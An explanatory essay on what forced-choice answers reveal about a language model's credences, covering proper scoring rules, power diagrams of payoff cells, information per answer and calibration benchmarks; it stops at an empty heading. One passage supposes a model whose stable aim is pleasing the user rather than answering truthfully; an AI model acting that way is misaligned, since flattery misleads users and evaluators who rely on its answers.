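# What a forced choice reveals about a language model's beliefs

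## Credences, payoffs and forced answers

A forced choice is a question with a fixed list of responses, from which the answerer must pick one. School exams use this format, and so does much of the testing of large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and assign a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next. A large part of the format's appeal is that a program can mark thousands of answers. The drawback is that an answerer who is nearly certain of an option gives the same response as one who barely leans towards it.

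Suppose a question has three options, A, B and C, and exactly one is true. One respondent gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and another gives them 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Both answer A, so their answers don't show that the second is more confident. Over many such questions, the second should be right far more often if its confidence is warranted. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, quote a group of benchmark designers who complain that two language models can reach the same accuracy on a test with different levels of uncertainty, much as two students can tick the same box with different degrees of understanding.

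The probabilities in the example are credences, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Credences over K options are K non-negative numbers that sum to one. The answer set is the list of responses that the question allows. It can differ from the list of options, since it may include "I don't know" or a range of probabilities. A payoff is what the answerer gains or loses from a given response when a given option is true. The expected payoff of a response is the sum of its payoffs under each option, each multiplied by the credence in that option.

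Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer earns nothing. The first answerer's expected payoff is then 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.50 for A, 0.30 for B and 0.20 for C. The second answerer's expected payoffs are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, so A is the best response for both. Now suppose that answering A when C is true loses two points. The first answerer's expected payoff from A falls to 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10, so B, still at 0.30, becomes its best response even though its credences haven't changed. The second answerer's expected payoff from A falls only to 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, so A remains its best response.

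With three options, each possible credence can be drawn as a point in an equilateral triangle of height 1 with corners A, B and C. The probability of A is the point's distance from the side opposite corner A, and likewise for B and C. (The three distances always sum to 1.) A corner stands for certainty, and the centre for a credence of one third in each option. The credence (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) lies halfway up towards corner A, a little nearer to B than to C, while (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) lies almost on corner A. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer nothing, A is the best response throughout a four-sided region that stretches from corner A to the centre, and both of these credences fall inside it.

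The expected payoff of a fixed response is linear in the credences, as Frongillo and Kash (2012) stress in *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*. Two responses therefore have equal expected payoffs along a straight line, which is why the edges of that region are straight. The regions for all the responses together form a power diagram.

### Reporting a probability and picking an option

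An evaluator who wants to tell the two answerers apart can ask for their credences, but under some payoffs an answerer may do better by exaggerating. A proper scoring rule is a payoff for reported probabilities that removes this incentive. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster maximises her expected score by reporting the distribution she actually holds, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Changing the sign of the score turns it into a penalty to be minimised. The review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) notes that both conventions are in use and that most recent work prefers penalties.

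The Brier score is the usual example for a yes/no question. The answerer reports a probability q that the answer is yes, and the penalty is the squared distance between q and the truth, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. An answerer with credence p in yes expects a penalty of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term on the right does not depend on the report. The first is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so only the honest report minimizes the expected penalty. With a credence of 0.7, an honest report has an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 1 raises it to 0.30, and reporting 0.5 raises it to 0.25.

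This works because the penalty is squared. Suppose the penalty is instead the plain distance between report and truth, which the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) call the absolute loss. The expected penalty is then p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in q, so its lowest point is at one end. The best report is 1 for any credence above one half and 0 for any credence below it. The answerer with a credence of 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 but only 0.30 by reporting 1. A self-interested answerer would therefore report only 0 or 1, even though the form accepts any number in between. An evaluator would learn very little from those reports about how sure the answerer was.

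The word "strictly" in the definition matters for the same reason. Suppose a test asks for a probability on each of three options but awards a point only if the option with the highest reported probability is true. Honest reporting is a best policy on this test, so the rule is proper. It is not strictly proper, because (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) scores the same as (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) whichever option is true. Marking a forced choice right or wrong likewise gives an answerer a reason to name the option it thinks most likely, but no reason to reveal how likely it thinks each option is.

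A forced choice is often enough for making a decision. Frongillo and Kash give the example of someone who wants to know whether to carry an umbrella, and who needs only a yes or no rather than a full probability distribution over tomorrow's rainfall. Evaluators go wrong when they treat answers collected for one decision as a record of the underlying credence.

### Four things that evaluators call a belief

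A further complication with language models is that evaluators use "belief" for several different quantities. The crudest is the option the model picks. It doesn't come in degrees, and it may change between runs if the answer is sampled from the model's output distribution.

The model's pick comes from its option probabilities, the probabilities that its next-token distribution gives to the answer labels or answer texts. They look like credences because they are numbers between 0 and 1. Evaluators with access to the model's output probabilities can read them directly, and others can estimate them by asking the question repeatedly. When the answer is a single token and the program samples from the unaltered distribution, the share of runs that end in A approaches the probability of the token "A". Keeling and Street object that these probabilities attach to tokens, whereas credences attach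 to propositions. Asked whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a model can assent with "Yes", "yes", "sure" or "absolutely", and it may also put some probability on "probably". The probabilities of the synonyms can easily be added up, but Keeling and Street see no obvious way to merge a 70% probability of the token "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably" into one degree of confidence. Rewording the question without changing its meaning can also shift all the figures.

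A stated probability is the number a model writes when someone asks how likely a claim is to be true. It at least concerns the right proposition, but it is also generated text, and the same model might have produced a different number from the same prompt. Good calibration, meaning that about 80% of the claims to which a model assigns 80% are true, does not establish whether the number reflects the model's credence. Keeling and Street cite a warning from earlier researchers that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person.

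The remaining quantity, the latent belief, is the credence that best predicts a model's responses to many prompts. It is a hidden variable that an observer has to infer, since it does not appear in any single output. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) infer it from sixteen responses to each case and treat a stated probability as one noisy measurement of it among others.

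On a single question, a model might pick A, give the token "A" a probability of 0.95, write "about 70%" when asked for its confidence in A, and then turn down bets that anyone with a credence above 0.6 in A would accept. These facts are consistent because they describe different things. Someone who reports that the model "believes A with 95% confidence" is using the token probability as the measure of belief without saying so.

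### Prediction and belief

Whether language models have credences is disputed. The view most favourable to the idea that they do is interpretationism. On this view, as the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman put it in a passage quoted by Smolin and Wilder, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Patterns in the system's overall behaviour are therefore enough. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, point out that an interpretationist does not look for a particular neuron or internal state that corresponds to the belief, and does not require the system to be conscious or intelligent.

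On this view, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) emphasise in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, beliefs and desires must be attributed together. The three-option example shows why. An answerer that responds B may think B the most likely option and want the point, or it may think A the most likely and want to avoid the penalty that A carries when C is true. Wilder, in *do llms have beliefs*, adds that an observer can rationalise any behaviour by attributing sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences, so such attributions are useful only against some standard of how a rational agent would act. Decision theory has such a standard. Savage's theorem shows that an agent whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility with a unique credence function, and with utilities fixed except for their scale and zero point. But the theorem relies on the agent's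 preferences over a very wide range of acts, and a multiple-choice answer provides only a tiny fraction of them.

Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic can accept every successful prediction and still deny that the model believes anything. One reason for denying this is representationalism, the view that a belief requires an internal state that represents the proposition and plays the right part in causing behaviour. Keeling and Street also take credences to be psychologically real states, because that seems to be what researchers who want honest models mean. In 2024 they thought it plausible that language models have such states but found the evidence inconclusive. By then, researchers had trained probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations, to predict better than chance whether a statement was true. Keeling and Street reply that a probe would also succeed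 if the activations encoded desires that happened to correlate with the truth. Even a state that did represent truth in a belief-like way might not come in degrees.

Interpretationists worry that small changes in a prompt can produce large changes in behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein regard this instability as potentially the most serious threat to attributing beliefs to language models, and they sketch two replies. Each session with a model may amount to a separate agent with its own beliefs, or one stable aim, such as pleasing the user, may underlie the shifting answers. The second reply may justify attributing beliefs to the model, but it makes them harder to infer from a test, because a model that aims to please is not answering to earn points.

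People are an imperfect standard of comparison here. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a short comic dialogue, a speaker defends using the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker argues that the beliefs researchers elicit from humans also depend on how the question is asked, and often fail to explain their decisions. The speaker then suggests "subjective distributions" instead, and the audience objects to "subjective".

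An evaluator can interpret forced answers without settling much of this dispute. Inferring a credence from a response requires that some credence, together with some payoffs, predicts what the model does. The calculation then works whether or not "credence" is the right name for what it recovers. If no credence predicts the model's behaviour, the interpretationist and the sceptic can agree that there is nothing to recover. The sceptic's doubts matter more when an evaluator says that a model lied or deceived, because that presupposes the model believed something other than what it wrote.

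How much a response narrows down the credence depends on what the evaluator assumes about the answerer. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer nothing, the response A is compatible with any credence in A of at least one third, though not with every way of dividing the rest between B and C. With the two-point penalty for answering A when C is true, the same response implies a credence in A of at least one half. If the answerer follows a noisy choice rule, which makes better responses more likely but not certain, the response A rules out no credence but makes some more probable than others. Which credences remain possible after a given response, and what must the evaluator assume about the payoffs, the choice rule and the steadiness of the credence across prompts to infer this?

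## The beliefs behind each answer form a power diagram

Suppose an answerer always picks a response with the highest expected payoff, and an evaluator knows the payoffs. From a response, the evaluator can then infer only that the answerer's credence lies in that response's cell, the set of credences at which no other response has a higher expected payoff. To learn more, the evaluator has to change the cells by changing the payoffs or the answer set, and payoffs can produce only certain kinds of cell.

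### Why every cell is convex and flat-sided

Write p(k) for the credence in option k, and u(r, k) for the payoff of response r when option k is true. The expected payoff of r is

U(r, p) = p(1)u(r, 1) + p(2)u(r, 2) + … + p(K)u(r, K).

Each credence appears once, multiplied by a fixed number, so the expected payoff is linear in the credences. In particular, the expected payoff at a mixture of two credences p and q is the same mixture of the two expected payoffs. For any λ between 0 and 1,

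U(r, λp + (1 − λ)q) = λU(r, p) + (1 − λ)U(r, q).

Suppose r is a best response at both p and q. Any rival response s does no better than r at p or q. At any mixture of p and q, the expected payoff of each response is a weighted average of its payoffs at p and q, with the same weights for both responses, so s does no better than r there either. The cell of r therefore contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Such a set is called convex, and it has no dents, holes or separate pieces.

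The sides of the cell are flat because the difference between two linear functions is linear. Response r does at least as well as s wherever U(r, p) − U(s, p) is zero or more. With three options, that difference is zero along a straight line across the triangle of credences, positive on one side and negative on the other. (With two options the boundary is a point, and with four it is a plane.) The cell of r is the part of the triangle where no other response does better than r.

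This argument assumes very little about the payoffs. They may be negative, differ from option to option, or reward a wrong answer, and the number of responses need not match the number of options. But the payoffs must be the ones the answerer acts on. If a model gives more weight to sounding helpful than to the points on offer, its cells may differ from the ones the evaluator drew. They are still convex and flat-sided as long as the model's own payoffs depend only on the response and the true option.

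### Sites, weights and squared distance

Convexity and flat sides are necessary, but they don't fully describe the partitions that payoffs can produce. For that one needs the power diagram, which generalises the more familiar Voronoi diagram. If every household in a town uses the nearest post office, the map divides into Voronoi cells, one around each office. In a power diagram, each site v(r) also has a weight w(r), and its cell consists of the points p for which

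‖p − v(r)‖² − w(r)

is smallest. Here ‖p − v(r)‖² is the squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between the coordinates. Increasing a site's weight enlarges its cell at its neighbours' expense.

One can picture a weight as a height. By Pythagoras, lifting a post office to a height h above a flat map adds h² to its squared distance from every point on the map. Lowering its weight by h² has the same effect, so a power diagram is a flat slice through an ordinary Voronoi diagram with one more dimension.

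Expanding the squared distance gives

‖p − v(r)‖² − w(r) = ‖p‖² − 2p·v(r) + ‖v(r)‖² − w(r),

where p·v(r) means the sum of the products of matching coordinates. The term ‖p‖² is the same for every response, so it has no effect on which response gives the smallest total. The remaining terms are linear in p. Dropping ‖p‖², dividing by two and reversing the signs shows that p lies in the cell of r when

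p·v(r) − ½‖v(r)‖² + ½w(r)

is larger than, or equal to, the same expression for every other response. Choosing the nearest site, after allowing for weights, is therefore the same task as choosing the largest of several linear functions, and so is choosing the response with the highest expected payoff.

To turn a payoff table into a power diagram, take the row of payoffs for response r as its site, and the sum of the squares of those payoffs as its weight. The terms ‖v(r)‖² and w(r) cancel, which leaves ‖p‖² − 2U(r, p). This quantity is smallest for the response with the highest expected payoff, so the cells match. To turn a power diagram into a payoff table, set

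u(r, k) = v(r, k) − ½‖v(r)‖² + ½w(r),

where v(r, k) is the coordinate of the site for option k. The last two terms add the same constant to every payoff in the row. Because credences sum to one, they add exactly that constant to the expected payoff, as the expansion requires. Every finite payoff table thus yields a power diagram, and every power diagram comes from some payoff table.

These conversion formulas appear in *A Geometric Perspective on Minimal Peer Prediction* (Frongillo and Witkowski, 2017), which studies how to pay people for answers that nobody can check. Each person's answer is compared with another person's, which takes the place of the true option. The result for multiple-choice questions is older. In *Eliciting truthful answers to multiple-choice questions* (2009), Lambert and Shoham worked out which questions a payment can induce a respondent to answer truthfully, with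 online questionnaires in mind. Frongillo and Kash extended Lambert and Shoham's theorem to private information other than probabilities, and credit the underlying geometry to papers that Franz Aurenhammer published in 1987.

### A payoff table with one costly mistake

In the earlier three-option test with a two-point penalty for answering A when C is true, the payoffs in each row of the table are the coordinates of that response's site.

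| Response | Payoff if A is true | Payoff if B is true | Payoff if C is true | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | −2 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

For the credence (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the squared distances to the three sites are 5.18, 0.78 and 0.98. Subtracting the weights gives 0.18 for A, −0.22 for B and −0.02 for C. B has the lowest figure and also the highest expected payoff, at 0.30 compared with 0.10 for A and 0.20 for C.

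If a, b and c are the credences in A, B and C, the expected payoffs are a − 2c for response A, b for response B and c for response C. A and B tie where a − 2c = b, A and C tie where a = 3c, and B and C tie where b = c. These three lines meet at (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), where every response has an expected payoff of 0.2. Without the penalty, they would meet at the centre of the triangle. The penalty shrinks A's cell from a third of the triangle's area to 15%, while B's cell grows to 40% and C's to 45%.

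The corners of A's cell are (1, 0, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.75, 0, 0.25). So the answer A implies a credence of at least 0.5 in A and at most 0.25 in C. The answer C is much less informative about A, because C's cell extends to (0.75, 0, 0.25). An answerer with credences of 0.74 in A and 0.26 in C would do best to answer C, even though its credence in A is nearly three times its credence in C.

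The site for A, at (1, 0, −2), does not lie in the plane of the triangle, since its coordinates sum to −1. Frongillo and Witkowski show that one can always move a site straight into the plane and adjust its weight without changing any cell. This puts A's site at (5/3, 2/3, −4/3), with a weight of 11/3. It lies outside the triangle, beyond the side AB and far from corner C. Without the penalty, it would be at corner A. A site is therefore not a typical credence for its response, and need not be a possible one.

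A response can also have an empty cell. If the test included a response with a payoff of 0.1 whatever the truth, no rational answerer would pick it, because the best of the other three always has an expected payoff of at least 0.2.

### Responses as slopes, with prices

The best-score function, G, gives the highest expected payoff available at each credence. It is easiest to draw for a yes/no question, where the only variable is p, the credence in yes. Suppose "yes" earns one point when right and loses three when wrong, while "no" earns one point when right and nothing when wrong. The expected payoff is 4p − 3 for "yes" and 1 − p for "no". These straight lines cross at p = 0.8, and G equals the higher one at each p. It falls from 1 at p = 0 to 0.2 at p = 0.8, then rises to 1 at p = 1.

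G is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The maximum of any set of linear functions is convex. With three options, the graph of G over the triangle looks like a bowl made of flat panels, with one panel above each cell and creases above the boundaries.

Each response corresponds to a slope of G. In the yes/no example, "no" has a slope of −1 and "yes" a slope of 4. The slope is the response's payoff when the truth is yes minus its payoff when the truth is no, so it measures how much the answerer stakes on yes. The rest of the payoff acts as a price. Convex analysis finds it with the conjugate of G, which assigns to each slope d the number

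G*(d) = the maximum over p of [dp − G(p)].

For d = 4 the maximum is 3, reached at every credence from 0.8 to 1. The expected payoff of "yes" is therefore 4p − G*(4) = 4p − 3. Answering "yes" is like buying a ticket for three points that returns four if the truth is yes. "No" has a price of −1, so the answerer receives one point up front and gives it back if the truth is yes. Frongillo and Kash prove that payoffs have this form in general. They compare the responses to goods on a menu with posted prices, and to bundles of securities in a prediction market, where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens.

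With three options, the expected payoff of each response has two slopes, one in b and one in c. Replacing a by 1 − b − c in the earlier table turns the expected payoff of A into 1 − b − 3c. Answering A is therefore equivalent to receiving one point, then losing one if B is true or three if C is true. Answering B or C gives no points at the start and earns one point if the chosen option is true.

Above any one cell, G is linear. Frongillo and Kash show that two credences share a slope of G exactly when G is linear between them. In the yes/no example, credences of 0.81 and 0.99 share the slope 4, so they lead to the same response. The points a model earns on many questions also do not reveal how its credences are spread within the cell. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.9 in yes on every question, and the truth is yes 90% of the time. Its average payoff will be about 0.6. A second, equally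 well-calibrated model has a credence of 0.82 on half the questions and 0.98 on the rest. It will average about 0.28 on the first half and 0.92 on the second, or about 0.6 overall.

The Brier score avoids this loss because its G has no straight stretches. An honest report has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so G(p) = p² − p, and its slope, 2p − 1, is different at every credence. Each possible report contributes one straight line that touches the curve at a single point. If the form accepts only 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, G consists of pieces of three of those lines, with creases at 0.3 and 0.7. The best answer is the permitted report closest to the answerer's credence, so the permitted reports are the sites of an ordinary Voronoi diagram.

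### Answers that no payoff can elicit

If an evaluator offers only two responses to a yes/no question, "sure" and "unsure", no payoff table can make the answerer pick "sure" when its credence in yes is below 10% or above 90% and "unsure" otherwise. The credences at which a response is best form a convex set, so if "sure" is a best response at 5% and at 95%, it is also a best response at 50%. The two-response format fails because "sure" doesn't indicate which answer the answerer is sure of. The evaluator can instead offer "surely yes", "surely no" and "unsure", so that each response covers a single interval, and merge the two "sure" responses afterwards.

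The variance of a yes/no outcome, p(1 − p), is a natural measure of uncertainty, but it has the same problem. It is 0.09 at credences of 10% and 90%, and higher everywhere between them. So no payoff based on a single outcome can make honestly reporting the variance the only best choice, but scoring the report against several outcomes can.

Cells also include their edges. Expected payoffs change continuously with credence, so if "no" is favoured at every credence below 0.8 and "yes" at every credence above it, the two responses tie at exactly 0.8, and no payoffs can make "yes" strictly better there. This hardly matters for a single threshold, but in other cases continuity rules out a whole type of question. Frongillo and Kash consider asking for the length of the shortest range that contains half of the probability. In their example, half of the probability is spread evenly from 4 to 6 and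 the other half evenly from 0 to 1, so the right answer is 1. If even a sliver of the second half moves into the stretch from 1 to 2, the right answer jumps to 2. If payoffs favour reporting 2 however small the sliver is, they cannot strictly favour reporting 1 when there is no sliver.

Some partitions cannot come from any payoff table, even though all their cells are convex, closed and flat-sided. Suppose an evaluator wants the response A if the credence in A is at least one half, and otherwise whichever of B and C is more likely. No payoff table makes this rule optimal. A would have to tie with B along part of the line a = ½, and with C along the rest of it. Each difference in expected payoff is linear, so if it is zero on part of a line, it is zero on the whole line. B and C would therefore tie with each other along all of a = ½. They must also tie along b = c, which crosses that line.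 A linear function that is zero along two crossing lines is zero on the whole triangle, so B and C would have equal expected payoffs at every credence, and the answerer would have no reason to choose the likelier one.

The evaluator can get the same information by asking two questions and adding the points. The first is whether A is true. The second is which of B and C is more likely, and the model gets a point if the one it names turns out to be true. Together the questions have four possible responses, and the boundary between B and C runs through the region where A is likely instead of stopping at its edge.

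A partition can also fail to be a power diagram when no boundary ends partway along a side. Suppose the answers are A, B, C and "unsure", and the cell for "unsure" is a small triangle in the middle. The boundaries between A and B, B and C, and C and A each run outwards from one corner of the triangle. If these boundaries are extended inwards, they must all meet at one point or all be parallel, because wherever A ties with B and B ties with C, A also ties with C. Boundaries twisted like the arms of a pinwheel do neither, so no payoffs can produce them.

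According to a talk abstract from Caltech's *Bray Theory Workshop*, this restriction depends on the answer set. If the report is a continuous quantity such as an average, strict incentives for honesty exist whenever the credences that share each report form a convex set. If there are only finitely many reports, these sets must form a power diagram, which is a stronger condition.

### A program that tests a partition

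Checking a partition by hand becomes tedious beyond a few cells. Borgwardt and Frongillo (2019), in *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, reduce the task to a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities. The evaluator supplies the boundaries. For each pair of neighbouring cells i and j, the points on i's side of the boundary satisfy n(i, j)·x ≤ h(i, j), where x is the credence, n(i, j) is a list of coefficients and h(i, j) is a number. The program then looks for a site s(i) and a number g(i) for each cell, and a multiplier λ(i, j) for each boundary, such that

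λ(i, j) n(i, j) = s(j) − s(i),

λ(i, j) h(i, j) = g(j) − g(i),

λ(i, j) ≥ 1.

The first two conditions require each boundary to be the set of points where s(i)·x − g(i) equals s(j)·x − g(j). In terms of payoffs, s(i) is the slope of a response's payoff and g(i) is the constant subtracted from it. The multipliers are included because multiplying both sides of an inequality by a positive number doesn't move the boundary. They must be at least 1 because otherwise the program could set everything to zero, which would put all the sites s(i) in the same place. This requirement excludes no genuine power diagram, since multiplying every s(i) and g(i) by a large enough constant will satisfy it.

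If the program has a solution, the partition is a power diagram, and the evaluator can write down a payoff table from the slopes and constant terms in the solution. Otherwise, no such table exists. The slopes and constant terms worked out above are a solution for the test with the heavily penalised mistake. The program has no solution for the instruction to answer A whenever the model's credence in A is at least one half. The boundaries between A and its two neighbours both lie on the line a = ½, so all three sites would have to lie on one line perpendicular to it. But the boundary between B and C requires the line joining their sites to run in a different direction.

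Borgwardt and Frongillo prove that the program needs only the boundaries inside the triangle, even if two cells would also meet outside it, where no credence can lie. The program has 15 unknowns for three cells that all border one another, and standard software routinely solves much larger problems. Getting the input into the right form may be harder, because a rule written in words does not always make clear whether its cells have flat sides.

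### From boundaries back to payoffs

An evaluator can multiply every payoff in the table by the same positive number, or add a bonus that depends on which option is true but not on the response, without changing the cells. The bonus raises the expected payoff of every response by the same amount, so it doesn't change which response is best.

Adding two points to every response when C is true removes the penalty from the earlier table. The payoffs become (1, 0, 0) for A, (0, 1, 2) for B and (0, 0, 3) for C, and the cells don't change. An answerer that maximises its expected payoff would respond identically to both tests, so you can't tell from its choices whether the test punished answering A when C is true or rewarded the alternatives.

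These are often the only changes that leave the cells unchanged. Frongillo and Witkowski prove this for the case where there are as many responses as options and all the cells meet at a single point where every option has some probability. The three-option test shows why. The difference between the expected payoffs of A and B is linear and is zero on the boundary between their cells, so the boundary determines it up to a positive factor. It must be α(a − b − 2c) for some positive α. Likewise, the difference between B and C must be β(b − c) for some positive β. Adding the two gives the difference between A and C, which is αa + (β − α)b − (2α + β)c. This must be zero wherever a = 3c, so the b term must be zero, which means that β equals α and the same factor scales all three differences.

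Frongillo and Kash state a broader version for "simple" diagrams, in which as few cells as possible meet at each corner (three, in a triangle). The combined test asks whether A is true and which of B and C is more likely. Its diagram is not simple, because four cells meet where a = ½ and b = c. The evaluator could make the first question worth ten times as much as the second without moving a boundary.

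The broader version also fails for yes/no questions with three or more responses, although the theorem as stated does not exclude them. Suppose "yes" and "no" each earn 0.2 points when right and lose 0.8 when wrong, while "unsure" always scores zero. The answerer should switch from "no" to "unsure" at a credence of 0.2 in yes, and from "unsure" to "yes" at 0.8. If "yes" instead earns 2 points when right and loses 8 when wrong, with the other payoffs unchanged, the thresholds stay at 0.2 and 0.8. On a yes/no question each boundary is a single point and the boundaries do not meet at a corner, so each threshold reveals only the ratio of gains to losses in one comparison.

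An evaluator who knows the boundaries can interpret each response without knowing the payoffs, because the boundaries determine which credences are compatible with it. Knowing only where the cells meet is not enough. Frongillo and Witkowski compare two payment rules whose cells meet at the same point, for instance (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The first awards 2, 3 or 6 points for a right answer of A, B or C and nothing for a wrong one. The second has the same cells as a test that awards one point for any right answer but deducts 1/2, 1/3 or 1/6 of a point for answering A, B or C, whether the answer is right or wrong. An answerer with the credence (0.58, 0.20, 0.22) does best to answer C under the first rule and A under the second.

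Where the uniqueness result applies, the boundaries also show how the answerer trades one kind of error against another. An evaluator who does not know the payoffs can therefore infer these trade-offs, provided there is some independent way to find the credences at which the answerer switches. If the answerer always picks a best response, its choices do not reveal the overall scale of the payoffs. The scale does affect choices under a noisy rule such as a softmax over expected payoffs, where multiplying all the payoffs by ten makes the answerer much less likely to pick an inferior response.

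## One answer, marked right or wrong

When a right answer earns one mark and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model that maximises its expected score picks the option it considers most likely to be right. If it answers A, its credence in A is therefore at least as high as its credence in any other option. Its credences in the K options sum to one, so its credence in A is at least 1/K. An evaluator cannot raise that bound without further assumptions, because a model with equal credence in every option could also answer A.

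The answer only loosely limits the model's credences in the other options. None of these can be above one half, because the credence in the chosen option would then also have to be above one half, and the two would total more than 1. If the model answers A on a four-option question, its credence in A could be 0.26 or 1, and the answer doesn't show how it ranks B, C and D.

### How much information an answer carries

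Information theory measures in bits how much an answer reduces uncertainty. A yes/no answer carries one bit if both replies were equally likely beforehand. An answer with K possible values carries at most log₂ K bits, which is 1 bit for two options, 1.585 for three and 2 for four. Reporting a credence for each of three options, in whole percentages that sum to 100, allows 5,151 different answers and so could carry up to 12.3 bits.

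How close an answer brings the evaluator to the credence depends on which credences were likely in the first place. Suppose there are three options and every point in the triangle of credences is equally likely. The three cells have equal areas, so the answer carries the full 1.585 bits. The cell for A has corners at (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 0, 1/2), and the line from corner A to the centre cuts it into two triangles of equal area. The average credence in A over a triangle is the mean of its values at the three corners. In both halves this is

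(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3 = 11/18 ≈ 0.61.

The remaining 7/18 divides equally between B and C, which gives each an average of 7/36, or about 0.19.

Before the answer, each credence has a mean of 1/3 and a variance of 1/18. After it, the evaluator's best estimate of the credence in A is 11/18 if the answer was A, which happens a third of the time, and 7/36 otherwise. The variance of that estimate is

(1/3)(11/18 − 1/3)² + (2/3)(7/36 − 1/3)² = 25/648,

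which is 25/36 of 1/18. One answer thus accounts for about 69% of the variance of each credence. The evaluator can still be well off the mark on a particular question. Estimating 0.61 for the chosen option leaves a root-mean-square error of 0.14, and the true figure is below 0.4 in 4% of cases and above 0.9 in 3%.

Most of these figures depend on the assumption of an even spread. Every distribution in this table is symmetric across the three options, so the answer carries 1.585 bits in every row.

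| Where the credences lie | Average credence in the chosen option | Standard deviation of each credence before the answer | Standard deviation after it | Share of variance the answer accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly across the whole triangle | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 69% |
| Evenly across the three corners where one option has at least 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 99.7% |
| Evenly across the central area where every option has at least 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.024 | 0.013 | 69% |
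| Almost exactly at a tie between two options, with the third near zero | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 25% |

If the answerer is always nearly certain, its answer nearly determines its credences. Near a three-way tie, the answer accounts for the same share of the variance as under the even spread, but there is very little variance to account for. A two-way tie is the worst case in the table, because the answer A doesn't show whether B or C was tied with it. The evaluator receives the same 1.585 bits but remains almost as uncertain as before.

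An answer can carry more bits when there are more options, but it reveals less about the credence in each option. With ten options, and every way of dividing credence among them equally likely, an answer can carry 3.32 bits, but the average credence in the chosen option drops to 0.29 and the share of variance in the credences that the answer explains drops to 51%.

An answer can also carry far fewer bits than the maximum. An evaluator who expects the answer A 90% of the time, and B and C 5% of the time each, gains only 0.57 bits on average. A noisy answerer also reveals less. If it picks each of three options with a probability equal to its credence in that option, instead of always picking the one it considers most likely, its answer carries 0.38 bits under the even spread.

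Evaluators seldom know how a model's credences are distributed. The bound of one third holds for any distribution, as long as the model picks the option it considers most likely, but the estimate of 0.61 comes mostly from assuming an even spread.

### What accuracy adds

Accuracy over many questions measures how often the model's top option is true. An evaluator can treat it as a measure of confidence only by assuming that the model's credences are well calibrated, in which case accuracy approaches the average credence in the chosen options. Even then, accuracy does not show how the credences vary around that average, because different sets of credences with the same average give the same expected accuracy. Without calibration, an accuracy of 70% on four-option questions is compatible with any average credence from 25% to 100%.

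Models with similar accuracy can differ in the confidence they report. In *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026), fifteen models answered 200 four-option questions three times each and stated the probability that each answer was right. The expected calibration error is the average gap, across ten bands of stated probability, between the stated probability and the share of right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an accuracy of 69.0% and a calibration error of 0.096, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had an accuracy of 69.4% and an error of 0.198, about twice as large. Gemini's Brier score of 0.213 was worse than the 0.1875 expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question reached 70.5% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.053.

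The leaderboard for Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, has a starker example. The models in second and third place have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 percentage points. Only 24% of the questions are multiple choice, but marking a written answer right or wrong also discards confidence. Both comparisons show that accuracy can't substitute for reported confidence. They don't prove that the models' credences differ, since a stated probability may not match the credence.

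An evaluator also can't interpret a calibration score without knowing the model's accuracy. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that attaches the same confidence q to every answer and is right with frequency a. Its expected calibration error is |a − q|. If two models always report 90% confidence, and one is right 60% of the time and the other 80%, their errors are 0.3 and 0.1, even though neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

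Yang and colleagues propose comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, and they find that this often reverses which model looks better calibrated. But selecting questions by outcome also distorts the scores. Suppose two models assign 70% confidence to every answer, are right 70% of the time and make their errors independently. Both are right on 49% of the questions and both are wrong on 9%, so their accuracy on the selected questions is 84%. These perfectly calibrated models would look underconfident by 14 points. The method can compare two models' confidence on the same questions, but it cannot establish whether either is calibrated.

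Accuracy can also miss progress during training. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model gets no credit for giving the right answer more probability until that answer overtakes the others. If a wrong option stays at 0.35, the model gets no credit when the right answer rises from 0.10 to 0.34, but full credit when it reaches 0.36. In the paper's tests on models with two billion parameters, scoring the probability of the right answer generally gave developers a more useful signal than accuracy did. Accuracy became more competitive in larger models.

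### Beliefs inferred from agreement

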